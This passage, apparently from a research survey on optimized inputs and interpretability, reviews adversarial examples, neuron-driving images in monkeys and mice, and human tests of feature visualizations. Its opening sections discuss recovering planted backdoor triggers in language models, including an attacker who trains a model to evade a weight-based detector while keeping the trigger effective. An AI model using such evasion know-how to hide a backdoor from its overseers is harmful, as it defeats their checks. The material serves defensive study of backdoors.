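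The planted triggers were often not local optima, so a search for the highest score could move past them to a neighbouring string. In models from the contest's development phase, Maloyan and colleagues easily found strings that scored better than the planted ones. The organizers tried to correct this in the final models, with limited success. These results are direct evidence, from trained networks, that the highest-scoring input need not be one the network learned from.

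The unplanted triggers may still be related to the planting despite the low recall, because BLEU compares wording and would miss a string that exploits the same backdoor in different words. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), whose team won one of the contest's tracks, report a hint of such a connection in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*. A search for one target converged much faster if it started from the planted trigger for another, even when the two had no evident relation. Running the same searches on the model from before the planting would show how much the unplanted triggers depend on it.

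### Recovery in 2025 and 2026

More recent methods recover some planted triggers well, but the best results rely on more than maximizing an output. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) uses the tendency of language models to memorize the examples that planted the trigger. Its scanner extracts memorized text and looks for the distinctive patterns of attention and output that triggers cause. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 altered models with no false alarms. Candidates drawn from memorized text are more likely to resemble the training data than strings found by an unrestricted search.

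This approach may fail when the cue is a meaning rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose planted cue was obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model related to the cue, and it was a plain question about a Harry Potter title, which would not have triggered the behaviour.

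Khilar recovered triggers without running the altered model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the altered model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. In all 14 ordinary cases on two small language models, one of which has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, the top-ranked candidate was part of the planted phrase. Decoy phrases in the training data shared words with the trigger but had no harmful effect, so a method that only detected unusual phrases would have failed.

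As in the image competition, comparison with clean models was essential. Khilar scored each token by how far its signal exceeded the usual level in clean retrained copies of the same model. In the three cases tested both ways, recovery fell to zero without this step. Token rankings from two unrelated clean copies had a correlation of 0.78, so most of the raw signal had nothing to do with a planted trigger.

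Khilar also deleted the recovered token from prompts, which reduced the trigger's success rate from 100% to an average of 5% across six cases, so the model did use that token. But restoring all the weights that the method had examined to their original values left the success rate at 97%, so the weights that revealed the trigger were not necessary for its effect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) similarly found that internal features which detect a trigger almost perfectly do not necessarily control the behaviour that follows.

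Khilar's method recovered nothing when the person planting the trigger knew about the statistic and trained the model to keep it low, and the trigger remained just as effective. The experiments used a synthetic task and models with fewer than 500 million parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work on much larger models.

Many methods that search for inputs still have trouble finding longer triggers. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), several older methods recovered a one-token trigger in some settings but did much worse than the study's own method on a three-token phrase. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) notes that a search limited to short phrases may recover only part of a trigger, though that can be enough to detect that one exists. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US research programme, found that reconstructing triggers gave acceptable detection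 results in more than half of its test rounds. It warns that the approach assumes a small, consistent trigger and can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same class.

Successfully detecting or repairing a backdoor is weak evidence that the planted trigger was recovered accurately. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) gives an example from image classifiers. If the backdoor's target class is known, retraining the network to ignore a supposed trigger reduces the real trigger's success rate to below 30%, even when the supposed trigger is a randomly generated image. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) adds a separate verification stage to distinguish planted triggers from strings that have a similar effect. This stage alters the prompt in several ways, including rewording it without changing its meaning.

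### Are planted cues too easy to find?

One objection to all these experiments is that planted cues are stronger and simpler than the features a network learns by itself. Casper and colleagues accept that training usually creates a strong association between a trigger and its response, so finding triggers may be much easier than finding real faults. If so, a method's success with planted cues is only weak evidence that it can find ordinary features. Failure is stronger evidence against the method, because one that misses a strong, simple cue should have even more trouble with a weak, complicated one.

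Their own data complicate this argument. No method could reliably recover the style cues, even though they worked on 82% to 100% of photographs. The natural objects worked on at most 43%, but across the original study and the competition, at least one method helped people recognize each of them. Whether the synthesis method could draw a cue mattered more than the cue's strength. Tagade and Rumbelow found that planted cues also have to compete with the natural features of the target class, so a search that misses a planted spoon in the "lawn mower" class may still show quite accurately how the network recognizes lawn mowers.

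The objection is more convincing when a method succeeds. Khilar cites an earlier attempt to find triggers through internal features. It worked on toy examples but failed on realistic ones. The natural-object cues are probably the best guide to ordinary learning. Casper and colleagues point out that a network learning to associate forks with cicadas is doing much the same as one learning to associate forks with food.

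### Explaining decisions and finding failures

Planted triggers are rarely the only inputs that set off the planted behaviour. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could elicit it, and the challenge's winning team found unplanted strings that did so for nearly every target. Whether an unplanted trigger counts as an artefact of the search or a real weakness depends on what the researcher wants to know.

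An input optimized to activate a classifier can warn of future errors even when it would be misleading as an explanation of past detections. Suppose a monitoring agency wants to explain the 2,000 detections its earthquake detector made last year, and finds through optimization that a steady 9 Hz hum would also produce a detection. If none of last year's recordings contained such a hum, the hum explains none of those detections. But if someone installs a pump that hums at 9 Hz next month, the detector will start raising false alarms.

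A planted backdoor that nobody has activated explains none of the decisions the network has made since training, though it may be the network's most dangerous property. A feature explains past decisions only if it was present in the inputs that led to them and changing it changes the output. An input reveals a possible failure if the system could receive it and would respond with the wrong output.

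Some optimized inputs could reach a system more easily than others. Anyone can type a nonsensical string into a chatbot, so the 0.987 in the Trojan Detection Challenge represents a real weakness even though the strings look nothing like ordinary text. An optimized seismic waveform is a weakness only if the ground, the instrument or an intruder with access to the data could produce it.

Casper and colleagues tested whether synthetic patches point to failures that ordinary objects could cause. They selected real image patches that activated the network in a similar way to the synthetic ones and pasted them into other photographs. This revealed some plausible faults, such as pictures of young children making the network mistake tandem bicycles for tricycles, probably because of a bias in the training data. But when the researchers tried to make the network mistake clothing for traffic-related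 objects, most synthetic patches worked on more than half of the photographs, while only one of 1,000 real patches did. Most of those synthetic patches had exposed a vulnerability to artificial patterns, with little sign that everyday objects would cause the same errors.

Someone investigating a past attack on a language model needs to find the exact trigger that was planted. The attacker's messages would contain that trigger, so searching the logs for a different string with the same effect would find nothing. The relevant challenge score for this purpose is 0.167.

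## Whether synthetic inputs work on other networks, real data and living neurons

Nobody knows in advance what an optimized input for an ordinary network should show, but researchers can test its patterns on other networks and on real data. If a pattern exploits an accident of one network's weights, it should have little effect on a separately trained network and be useless for predicting the labels of real inputs. A pattern that affects another network or helps predict real labels is not specific to the network it came from.

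### Learning from images that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They studied adversarial examples, such as the barely altered photo of a school bus that a network labels an ostrich. Searching for one is much like activation maximization restricted to inputs very close to one photograph. To a person, the change usually looks like faint noise.

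Ilyas and colleagues asked whether this noise also helps to classify ordinary photographs. They defined a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. For two classes, with labels $y$ of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after the worst small change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

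A useful but non-robust feature predicts the labels of ordinary photographs, but a slight change to a photograph can reverse its prediction. Both definitions describe the data, so a feature can be useful in this sense even if a particular classifier ignores it.

The experiment had five steps:

1. Train a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. Choose a target class for each training photograph, and alter the photograph slightly until the network assigns it to that class.
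3. Give the altered photograph the target class as its label, so that a picture of a dog may now have the label "cat".
4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered photographs alone.
5. Test the new network on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

The researchers ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on a reduced version of ImageNet. The changes to each CIFAR-10 image had a total length of at most 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread over the image's 3,072 numbers, that is a typical change of about 0.9% of the range. The researchers chose the target classes either at random or by a fixed rule that always replaced a given class with the same other class.

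| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The version with fixed targets is the harder test, because the visible content of the training images is consistently misleading. If every training image of a dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call ordinary dogs cats and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%, so it often relied on the faint alterations instead, and these alterations resemble something in ordinary photographs.

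A simplified example shows why a private pattern could not produce this result. Suppose a network classifies photographs as dogs or cats by adding three measurements, and outputs "dog" if the total is positive. Visible shape is 5 for dogs and −5 for cats, a faint texture is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and a third measurement is 0 in every real photograph. An ordinary dog scores 6. A small change to the pixels can lower the texture or the third measurement by 8, which brings the total to −2 and changes the output to "cat".

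If the search changes the texture, the images labelled "cat" have negative texture and those labelled "dog" have positive texture. A new network can learn this rule, which also works on ordinary photographs. If the search changes the third measurement instead, the new network can learn an equally consistent rule from the altered images, but that rule will be useless on ordinary photographs, where the measurement is always 0. The original network uses texture as a feature, while changing the third measurement only makes images acceptable to it.

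Ilyas and colleagues also trained five different network designs on the images with fixed targets. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images. This fits their explanation that adversarial examples transfer because separately trained networks learn similar non-robust features.

Researchers use regularizers to remove fine patterns in optimized inputs that look meaningless. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this hides predictive features that the network relies on. Their experiment shows that looking like noise is poor evidence that a pattern is irrelevant to real photographs, though it doesn't show that all the noise in an unregularized image comes from such features.

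### Visible traces and leaked labels

The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment on the experiment. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently reproduced the central result, and that no attempt at replication failed. The commenters disagreed more about why the result occurred.

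Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, checked whether the alterations contained weak traces of visible features. He trained a simple classifier on the altered CIFAR-10 images, using only ten features that provably resist small changes. With random targets, it classified 23.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, so visible features explain part of the 63.3% that the network of Ilyas and colleagues reached. Goh compares his 23.5% with a total of 88% instead, which understates the share. With fixed targets, his classifier scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so leakage doesn't explain the 43.7% their network reached with those targets.

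Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that this kind of learning doesn't require the alterations. He trained a network briefly, until it classified 63.1% of test photographs correctly, and kept only the 18,768 training photographs it got wrong, with its wrong answers as labels. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled photographs classified 49.7% of the ordinary test set correctly. Wallace also used a handwritten-digit classifier to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8", and trained a new network on those pictures and labels. The new network classified 91% of real digits correctly without having seen one in training.

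Wallace's explanation is that the wrong labels leak information about the network that produced them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept this but think it supports their view, because the leaked information is the set of features that the first network uses. If a half-trained network labels a horse on grass a frog because the picture is green, a new network trained on that label can learn that green suggests "frog", which is often true of real frogs.

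The clothing experiment is also evidence that unrealistic inputs can reveal how a network works. A digit network's outputs for pictures of clothing contained enough information to reconstruct much of how it classifies digits. However, nobody selected those pictures for their effect on the network, and the new network learned from many of them. A single input chosen because it produces an extreme response is a much less representative sample.

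### Patterns that stay with one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built alterations that fool one network and almost no other. The usual search reduces the loss for the target class $y_{\text{target}}$ on the network $f$ under attack. Nakkiran added a term that keeps ten other networks $f_i$ confident of the correct class $y$:

$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big]$$

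He then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, always using the next class in the list as the target. The results below are for changes of at most 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel.

| | Usual search | Search with the added term |
|---|---|---|
| Alterations that fool the network under attack | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Alterations that fool a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on ordinary photographs after training on the altered ones | 23.7% | 2.5% |
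| Ordinary photographs assigned to the next class in the list | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The first network accepted both kinds of alteration almost equally often, so its score could not be used to tell them apart. Only the usual kind had much effect on other networks or helped a new network classify real photographs. The 2.5% is below chance because the new network learned to match the visible content of the images to the wrong labels.

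Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The usual search gave 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for fixed ones. Alterations designed not to transfer gave 11.3% and 7.8%. The 11.3% is the clearest evidence that these alterations contain almost nothing useful, because random targets make the visible content uninformative rather than misleading.

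Crawford and colleagues also measured how often the usual search, which doesn't take other networks into account, finds private patterns. They gave each original image and its altered version to four separately trained copies of the network and measured how much the copies' average output changed. They divided this change by the typical difference in output between real images of the two classes, so a value near 0 means that the alteration hardly affected the copies. Among successful alterations of up to 3/255 per pixel, 39.6% had a value below 0.1. The share fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, so when larger alterations were allowed, the search mostly found patterns that the copies also responded to.

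This trend may not hold for optimized inputs in general. These changes are all tiny, but a search from random noise can end far from any photograph. There, networks with almost the same accuracy may respond in opposite ways. The measure also depends on the copies learning similar boundaries between classes, and Crawford and colleagues say this may not happen for every design or dataset.

Their other finding suggests a quick check. They flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered images slightly, as they had the training images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their target class 95.1% of the time, but those designed not to transfer kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% returned to their original class. An optimal waveform that loses its high score when shifted by a few samples would be suspect for the same reason, provided the detector's training included such shifts.

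Nakkiran also showed that private patterns can arise when the data contain no fragile features. His images were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and 10% had the wrong label. A simple classifier can solve this task and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A large network trained until it had memorized nearly all the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data prevented this. An earthquake detector could develop similar weaknesses if some of its "noise" recordings contain small earthquakes that the catalogue missed.

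Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They add that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between transfer and usefulness, since the patterns that failed to transfer were also useless for training. The two sides largely agree on this link, which makes testing for transfer to separately trained networks a reasonable way to screen out patterns specific to one network.

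### Networks that learn without labels

Transfer may still be limited to networks that learned in the same way. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested non-robust features on networks that learn from images without labels. These networks learned by matching different versions of the same image, filling in missing patches, or removing added noise. For each method, they trained a network on images containing mainly non-robust features, then trained a simple classifier on what the network had learned. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy obtained with ordinary images.

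Across the four kinds of training on CIFAR-10, including ordinary training with labels, the lowest ratio was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. Adversarial examples transferred well between networks of three designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training and not "real" features.

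That conclusion depends on a strict definition of "real". A network trained with labels can use a pattern on every photograph even if the pattern helps only networks trained that way, and this use is what matters for explaining the network. The result matters more to anyone who wants to learn about the world from an optimized input. Ten earthquake classifiers may share a pattern because of how people train classifiers, and a network that learned from unlabelled seismograms might not respond to it.

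### Showing optimized images to animals

Neuroscientists have extended tests of transfer from artificial networks to brains. They show an animal many images, record how strongly some of its neurons respond, and fit an artificial network that predicts those responses. They then optimize an image in the model, show it to the animal and record again. The review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* calls such experiments "closed-loop". The last step can fail because the neurons may not respond as the model predicts.

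Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, recorded from macaque V4, an area midway through the visual system, at sites where an electrode may pick up several neurons at once. Their synthetic images pushed the activity of targeted sites beyond naturally occurring levels. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, which reuses their recordings, reports that they came from three monkeys and that the naturalistic images were 640 greyscale pictures of computer-generated objects on random backgrounds. The "natural" levels were therefore responses to a limited set of partly artificial pictures, and a larger set of photographs might have included stronger stimuli.

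In the same year, Walker, Sinz and colleagues applied the approach to V1, the first visual area of the cortex, in mice in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*. A later experiment of this type, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026), synthesized varied images that were meant to excite a neuron about as much as its single best image. As a control, it also tested randomly altered versions of the best image, which were closer to it pixel by pixel than the synthesized images were. Across neurons, the altered versions produced only 55% of the response that the synthesized images did. The difference was statistically significant in 36.8% of individual neurons, or 20.8% after correction for the number of tests. The neurons were therefore responding to particular content that the model had identified, rather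 than to anything that roughly resembled the best image.

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) recorded from the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late visual area, in six macaques. Each site's firing rate guided the search directly, so they needed no model of the neuron. A network trained on photographs generated 40 images at a time. The researchers kept the ten most effective images and mutated and recombined the underlying codes to produce 30 more, repeating this for up to 250 rounds.

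In 45 of 46 experiments, responses to the synthetic images changed significantly during the search, and they generally rose. The strongest response to a synthetic image differed significantly from the strongest response to a natural one in 25 of the 46 experiments. The synthetic image produced the stronger response in 24 of those 25. In the other one, the site responded slightly more to photographs of a familiar animal-care worker in a mask and gown.

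Separate searches on different days produced similar images for one neuron: a brown shape topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots. When Ponce and colleagues showed it 2,550 natural images, five of the ten that drew the strongest responses were of a monkey's head and torso. They also report that they could predict a neuron's response to a new image from how similar the image was to the neuron's evolved images. This is more relevant to ordinary vision than a record firing rate, because it connects the evolved images to responses across many other images. It doesn't isolate the feature responsible, since a photograph may resemble an evolved image in several ways.

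### Recent experiments with macaques

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tested small changes to photographs, like those in adversarial examples, on living neurons. They recorded from about ten sites in a macaque's inferior temporal (IT) cortex one day and fitted a model overnight. The next day, they showed the animal new photographs with nearly imperceptible changes, which they had used the model to design so as to activate chosen sites without affecting the others. They ran six such experiments in three monkeys.

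In one experiment, unaltered photographs produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second at a targeted site, and altered ones averaged 514. At another site, the average rose to 252, above the normal range of 78 to 223. At a third, it reached 152, within the normal range of 27 to 164. When the researchers targeted combinations of sites, the intended change was typically about 2.5 times as large as the unintended change. Patterns that people hardly see can therefore affect both a monkey's visual system and an artificial network, although the model had the advantage of being fitted to the same sites a day earlier.

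The model usually predicted which combinations would be easier to activate, but it overestimated how strongly the neurons would respond. It also predicted that no single pattern would have a consistent effect when added to every photograph, so each photograph needed its own alteration. If that is right, one optimized picture cannot summarize the changes that would activate a site during normal vision.

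Two other recent studies address limitations of relying on a single optimized image. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2025) synthesized images that maximize or minimize the predicted responses of neurons in macaque V1 and V4. The minimizing images can reveal features that lower a neuron's response. The researchers also ran more than a million naturalistic images through the same predictive models to check both extremes against realistic examples. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy* (2026), the responses of a single macaque neuron guided two searches at once, each with a different image generator. Content that appears in both results is less likely to be an artifact of one generator.

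### A face area that exists only in a model

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimized images for a model of the human brain but did not test them on people. The model, TRIBE v2, predicts brain activity as measured by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen. Its inputs come from V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video. Bladon and Bent froze both networks and searched for still images that raised the predicted activity of one brain region relative to the rest of the cortex.

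For the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects, all five random starts produced eyes, noses or mouths. The researchers did not use an image generator, so the facial features must have come from the two networks and not from a separate model of what pictures look like. They then compared the predicted activity with that for other images:

| Image | Predicted activity in the face area |
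|---|---|
| Optimized, colour | +0.343 |
| Optimized, greyscale | +0.339 |
| Photograph of a face | +0.080 |
| Drawing of a face | +0.039 |
| Random noise | −0.020 |

The greyscale result is the fairer comparison, because Bladon and Bent had also converted the photograph to greyscale. They describe the optimized image as driving the area roughly four times as hard as the photograph did. That ratio depends on the one photograph used and on what level counts as zero. With the level for noise as zero, it is about 3.6. The colour image also had a layer of fine texture that the researchers consider adversarial, so part of its score may have little to do with faces.

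Every number in the table is a model's output. TRIBE v2 learned from people's responses to natural video, and that training never tested its predictions for images like the optimized one. The +0.343 could reflect a real property of the face area, or it could be an error that training never corrected, like the invented detector's response to large values of $b$. Rerunning the model would give the same number either way. But when Bashivan and colleagues showed their images to monkeys, the neurons could have failed to respond. Gaziv and colleagues found that even a model fitted to the same neurons a day earlier predicted larger effects than they measured.

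The images still indicate that TRIBE v2 associates facial features with the face area, although nobody programmed it to do so. The model is harder to interpret for other regions. Images for a region that responds to places contained mostly straight lines, and the image optimized for V3, an early visual area, produced a stronger prediction for neighbouring V4 than for V3. Bladon and Bent leave comparisons with human observers and brain recordings to future work. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) likewise synthesized images to activate models of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. The high predicted activity for those images is evidence only about the models until someone records a brain's response to them.

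### Shared patterns and real decisions

Even a pattern that transfers may never determine how a network classifies a real input. In the example with dogs and cats, the faint texture predicts the class perfectly, and a new network could learn from it to classify ordinary photographs. But removing it from a real dog only lowers the total from 6 to 5, so the classification is still "dog". The network uses the texture, since the score changes, but visible shape determines every real decision. The attack succeeded by pushing the texture to −7, a value that no real photograph has.

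Separate networks can also accept the same impossible input. Two detectors that add up evidence for P waves would both give a high score to a waveform with ten P waves in a row. The waveform would transfer between them, and each P wave in it might resemble a feature that both detectors use, but no earthquake produces the whole sequence. Similarly, when a synthetic image makes a neuron fire faster than any natural image does, the result shows a response that the neuron is capable of but doesn't give to natural images.

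Two networks can also agree because they share training data. If every earthquake recording in a collection comes from one station, several detectors trained on it may learn that station's background hum, and an optimal waveform containing the hum would work on all of them. Trying the waveform on detectors trained on recordings from other stations would be a stronger test.

Seismologists could also adapt the relabelling experiment by slightly altering noise recordings until a detector classified them as earthquakes, and earthquake recordings until it classified them as noise. They would then train a new detector on the altered recordings, using the first detector's answers as labels. If the new detector learned the visible waveforms, it would score well below 50% on ordinary recordings. A score above 50% would mean the alterations contained a pattern that helps identify real earthquakes.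 To find out whether that pattern caused a particular detection, seismologists would still have to remove it from the original recording and run the first detector again.

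## Whether people can predict a network's responses from synthetic inputs

Researchers usually make optimized images for people to look at. An image whose patterns transfer to other networks and to real data is still a poor explanation if people draw the wrong conclusion from it.

One way to measure whether it helps is to ask people to predict how the network will respond to photographs they haven't seen before. The researchers show a person some reference images for a unit, followed by two new photographs, only one of which activates the unit strongly. Someone who has understood what the unit responds to should pick the right photograph more often than the 50% expected from guessing. If a person knows the answer in a share $k$ of the trials and guesses in the rest, the accuracy is

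$$a = k + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - k)$$

An accuracy of 80% therefore corresponds to knowing the answer 60% of the time. Because the test uses real photographs, an image that the network merely accepts should not help people much. But people can choose correctly for the wrong reason, for example by recognizing something that usually accompanies the feature.

### Optimized images against photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran this test on Inception-V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They made synthetic references with Olah and colleagues' method, and as a simple baseline they used photographs that strongly activated the same unit.

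Ten people familiar with such networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 units. The references for each unit were nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible. The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them without this background, and covered 80 units. It used four sets of references equally often, ranging from one strongly activating image to all 18 images.

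| References shown | Accuracy with synthetic images | Accuracy with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, nine strongest and nine weakest | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment, nine strongest and nine weakest | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment, one strongest image only | 64% | 73% |

Without any references, accuracy was close to chance, so the synthetic images did help people predict how the units respond to photographs. But photographs helped more, which surprised the researchers. In the first experiment, people made more than twice as many errors with synthetic references as with photographs, and their correct answers took about 3.7 seconds longer. The size of the gap is uncertain because accuracy with synthetic images differed by ten percentage points between the two experiments.

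Experts did no better than other people. The results were also similar whether the researchers chose units at random or picked ones that seemed easy to interpret, so an unlucky choice of units doesn't explain them.

The new images were photographs, which might seem to give photographs an unfair advantage over synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are supposed to help with natural inputs. They add that researchers often describe optimization's independence from natural images as a strength, because it should isolate what a unit responds to. If it did, the synthetic images should have made the choice easier.

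### Covering part of a photograph

A test that requires people to identify the cause of a response should favour optimized images more. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a perturbation test of this kind, in which people predict the outcome. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, one with a plain square where it reduced the activation most and the other with the square where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more strongly.

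The experiment covered 18 units of Inception-V1. Each of five groups of 50 online participants saw a different kind of reference:

- Synthetic references led to an accuracy of about 67%.
- Photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch all led to 66% or 67%.
- Without references, accuracy was 60%.

All the references helped a little, but none was significantly better than another. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible, without using any references, was right 63% of the time.

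This is evidence against the claim that optimization separates causes from correlates in a way people can use, but it is weaker evidence than the first comparison. The margins of error are wide enough that synthetic images could still have an advantage of about five points, and a square of fixed size may cover several features or only part of one. The test also doesn't reproduce the advantage photographs had in the earlier task. Photographs may have done better there partly because people could match whole scenes without knowing which part mattered.

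### Larger and newer networks

Both experiments used a single network from 2014. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the task of choosing between two photographs for nine networks, with 84 randomly chosen units in each. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

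With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for every network, and none was easier to interpret than Inception-V1. Synthetic references were less helpful than photographs for all seven networks the researchers tested them on. The researchers left out two vision transformers, a newer design, because no method of making optimized images for them was generally accepted. Training a ResNet-50 to resist adversarial changes made its synthetic images considerably more useful, but photographs were still far better.

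In this study, the researchers adjusted the search until the synthetic images activated their units at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset, so weak optimization can't explain the poor results.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this kind of test. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could still rule out the wrong answer because it resembled the *weakly* activating references.

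Elimination could account for some of the advantage of photographs, since weakly activating photographs are probably easier to recognize than weakly activating synthetic images. It can't account for all of it, because photographs still had a nine-point advantage when Borowski and colleagues showed only one strongly activating image, which left participants with no weakly activating references to use for elimination. With all 18 references, the advantage was 19 points.

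The flaw matters more for comparisons between networks. The 2023 study put the ResNet-50 slightly ahead of the vision transformer, at 83% against 80%. Measured from the new baselines, the transformer is ahead, at about 26 points above baseline against 23. This makes the finding that no network is much easier to interpret than the others less secure.

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that people couldn't solve by eliminating a wrong answer. In one, people clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to appear. In the other, they described the feature in words. The researchers tested six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median clicking score ranged from 71 for DINOv2, a general-purpose network trained without labels, to 86 for a conventional classifier of the same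 size. All four general-purpose networks scored below that classifier on both tasks. A network's accuracy at recognizing images did not significantly predict either score, but six networks are too few to rule out a connection.

Every participant in that study saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and maps of where the feature appeared, all at once, so the results can't show which of these helped. Other recent studies compare synthetic methods with one another. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment that uses the task with covered photographs, with only synthetic images as references. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate and describe images made by several methods, and their own method did best.

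Automated evaluations haven't shown whether newer synthetic images help people predict a network's responses better than photographs do. Colin and colleagues discuss one that replaces human participants with a measure of how similar two images look, and its results correlate with people's. Görgün and colleagues used CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, to identify the class that each optimized image represented. CLIP was right for 67% of the images they optimized for a ResNet-50, compared with 7% for a standard method and 69% for real photographs. Natural examples have helped people more than synthetic ones in every direct comparison using the original task, but those comparisons cover older synthetic methods and mostly convolutional networks.

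### Less extreme photographs

All the results so far come from photographs at the extremes of a unit's activation range. In the 2023 study, the strongly activating photograph people had to pick ranked roughly between 181st and 200th out of about 1.3 million. A person might recognize such an extreme case and still not know how the unit responds to ordinary photographs.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in 2023 with two versions of ResNet-50. They kept the same references but chose new photographs that activated the unit less extremely, starting at the 99th percentile. About 13,000 photographs activate the unit more strongly than those at that level. Accuracy with photographic references fell sharply there, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Accuracy with synthetic references was close to chance by the 99th percentile.

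The objection is therefore right that the original scores exaggerate how well people understand a unit. But it doesn't help the case for optimized images, which became nearly useless after a small change to the task. An earthquake detector has the same problem, because its difficult decisions concern weak events near the threshold. Being able to recognize its highest-scoring recordings may be of little use for predicting those decisions.

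The harder task may be unfair because moderately activating photographs may contain different features from the strongest ones. The researchers reply that the activations form a single peak that tapers off smoothly, with no separate group at the top. This makes a sharp change in behaviour less likely but doesn't exclude a gradual one. For example, a unit that adds up evidence for wheels and for curved edges could have a smooth range of activations, with wheels in the strongest photographs and only curved edges in the moderate ones.

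### When natural examples mislead

Natural examples, like the photographs of birds on branches, often can't separate features that occur together, and the prediction test may not reveal the confusion. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most would probably all show birds. Someone who wrongly concluded that the unit detects birds would still choose a photograph of a bird over one of a car, which would count as a success. The mistake would show only with a less usual pair, such as a feather duster and a plucked chicken.

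Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that natural examples can be misleading in a language model. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a widely used model from 2018, and looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in its last layer. For one neuron, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date. Those from a collection of novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list suggests a clear but different interpretation of the neuron.

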